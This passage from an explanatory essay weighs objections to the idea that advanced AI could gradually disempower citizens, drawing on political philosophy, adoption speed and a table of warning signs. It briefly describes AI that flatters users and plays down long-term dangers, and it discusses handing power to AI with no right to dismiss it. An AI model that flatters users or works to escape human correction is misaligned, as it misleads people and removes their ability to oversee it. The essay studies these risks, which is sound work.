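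The participants were colleagues selling items such as ping-pong balls and snowboards, and politics involves more than bargaining. But the experiment shows that people can feel well represented when they aren't. Citizens whose AI representatives were weaker than those of the companies they were dealing with might still say in a survey that they were satisfied.

People might also choose representatives that tell them what they want to hear. Davidson raises this possibility when he makes the best case he can against his own view. In his scenario, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers, and those users take warnings from more truthful systems as attacks. He doesn't find the whole scenario likely, partly because an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it. But in Sharma and colleagues' study, users rated some misleading conversations highly, which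 suggests that there is demand for flattery.

### Time to put things right

Davidson also thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens. A coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond, so researchers should prepare for those now. A slow loss of influence would be visible for years, during which people would come to understand it better and get more capable AI to help fix it.

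This is a reasonable argument about what to work on first, but it is less convincing as a prediction that people would fix the problem. Americans' external efficacy fell for decades while political scientists were measuring it, and nobody reversed the decline. People would be more likely to miss a loss of influence itself, which is harder to measure.

A loss of influence could also become impossible to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, a population with very little influence is not permanently disempowered if it can still rebuild what it lost. The danger is that people would need the influence they are losing to get it back.

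*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this might happen. Human deliberation starts to look slow and quarrelsome, so governments delegate more decisions to AI, until people are too out of practice to challenge those decisions. A government could interrupt this sequence at several points, though the paper presents it as almost inevitable. For example, the government could require some officials to decide a sample of cases without AI every month.

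Even a slow decline in citizens' influence can leave little time for reform. As a rough calculation, suppose citizens lose 5% of their remaining influence every year and need at least half of what they started with to push through a major reform. They would fall below half in the fourteenth year. If they recognise the problem only after ten years, when they have about 60% left, a reform that takes five years will come too late. With a loss of 2% a year they would have more than thirty years, but nobody knows how fast the decline would be.

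Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on the use of AI before those governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early is sensible for any measure that will be harder to pass later. But a law passed early can still be repealed, so the tax would protect people for longer if it paid for something that many voters would fight to keep.

The best sign that a mistake can be corrected is that the people who would correct it are independent of the system that made it. Australia's courts did not need the welfare department's software to rule on Robodebt. If judges, auditors and journalists all relied on the same few AI models as the government, a fault in those models could mislead them all at once.

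### Will AI spread slowly enough?

Some researchers expect institutions to have plenty of time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Each of these stages has its own limits on speed. A hospital, for example, can buy software in an afternoon but may need years to change how its doctors work.

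Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking it. This prediction matters more to the gradual disempowerment argument than the speed of automation, because a state that took forty years to automate its offices and army could end up in the same position as one that did it faster. But companies and governments will go on needing people if their AI always requires human control.

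As of the end of 2026, AI has improved very fast and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such progress to continue quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. In their first tests, AI agents could not carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

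Adoption has been more ordinary. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Governments can be slow to adopt AI even when they want to move fast, as Albania's experience with its AI minister shows. Chatbots spread much faster, but people can start using them without reorganising an office.

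The events of 2026 support the view that AI can improve much faster than institutions adopt it, but they don't show that institutions will use the extra time well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. A year and a half later, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, but the second makes adaptation sound much less automatic.

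*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. A recession, a war or a political decision to slow down could interrupt that progress and give citizens another chance to set the terms for AI.

### Good results without a say

Davidson questions whether people should want to keep their influence, as the objections so far assume. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better on every count. Refusing to hand over decisions to it might be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make them. He adds that delegation could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want.

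That is a claim about outcomes. A wise AI might work out what a town's residents need and give them exactly the hospital they would have voted for. They influenced that decision only if the AI would have acted differently had they wanted something else. If so, they still have influence without having to vote. If the AI does what it thinks is best for them whatever they want, they are governed well but have no influence.

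Philosophers have long argued about whether the second situation is missing anything. Elena Ziliotti describes some who value democracy for its own sake and others who value it only as a means to good results.

Niko Kolodny made a well-known case for the first camp in 2014, arguing that an equal say is part of living together as equals, with nobody superior or inferior to anyone else. A servant whose master treats her well is still a servant, because what happens to her depends on his will. In the outcome that Davidson thinks more likely, a few people control the AI that governs everyone else, and by Kolodny's argument, generous payments would not make the rest their equals.

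Kolodny's principle is that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say. The principle applies less clearly if AI decides everything, because a procedure that gives no human a say doesn't break it. An objection to that arrangement needs the further idea that people should govern themselves, which many people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey seemed to hold.

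Another argument for giving people a say is that they disagree about what a good result is. If one resident wants the hospital and another wants lower taxes, somebody has to decide whose idea of a good result the AI should pursue. An equal vote is a fair way to decide that, and it is still needed if the AI becomes more intelligent.

The second camp replies that what matters is how people's lives go. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that appeals to equality fail to justify representative government, while arguments from its results succeed. Elections already give a few hundred politicians far more say than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with a theory based on equal influence. According to the 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy, John Stuart Mill thought democratic lawmaking makes rulers consider people's interests,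 draws on more people's knowledge, and improves citizens' character. If AI could make better laws without elections, someone who cared only about results would have to consider giving elections up.

Even that person has a reason to be careful. Say that human government gives people 100 units of well-being a year, and AI government would give them 110. But there is a 10% chance that the AI turns out to serve them badly and gives them 40. Handing over power for good is worth, on average,

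0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 40 = 103

Suppose that keeping the power to dismiss the AI costs 2 units a year in delays and elections, but lets people return to human government if things go wrong. Ignoring the time it takes them to notice, that is worth

0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 100 = 107.2

As Davidson says, using the AI is better than refusing it, but using it while keeping the right to dismiss it is better still. With these numbers, giving up that right makes sense only if the chance of failure is below about 3%. Citizens must also be able to manage without the AI if they dismiss it. If they had forgotten how to run a hospital, they would not get 100 units by trying to run it themselves again.

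Concern for good outcomes therefore supports delegating many decisions but permanently giving up very little power. People who value having a say for its own sake will want to keep more than the power to intervene in an emergency. They would consider a country worse off if its citizens never decided anything, even if that emergency power worked and was never needed.

### What would tell the positions apart

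No observation can settle whether having a say matters in itself. The other disagreements are partly about facts that researchers could start investigating now.

| Protection | A sign that it works | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | After an election, automated services change as the winners promised. | New ministers keep the old system because nobody knows how to alter it. |
| Wealth | Ordinary households receive a growing share of profits as wages shrink. | Ownership narrows, and governments keep postponing taxes on AI. |
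| AI representatives | People who use them win more disputes with companies and public agencies. | People win fewer disputes but say they are satisfied. |
| Time to correct mistakes | Agencies fix errors faster and can still run a service without AI. | Each serious error takes longer to fix than the last. |
| Slow adoption | Employers can't do without the people who direct their AI. | Staff approve whatever the AI proposes, and nothing changes when they leave. |

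A more direct test would follow many countries over decades and check whether policy tracks public opinion less closely as wages supply less of the government's revenue. Researchers would need to compare countries where elections stayed fair, since the disagreement is about whether fair elections are enough, and find cases in which most citizens disagreed with the owners of AI companies. The fear that governments will stop listening would look exaggerated if majorities kept winning a good share of those cases in countries that hardly taxed wages. Kulveit and colleagues would have the evidence they now lack if majorities won less and less often, even with honest elections and generous public services.
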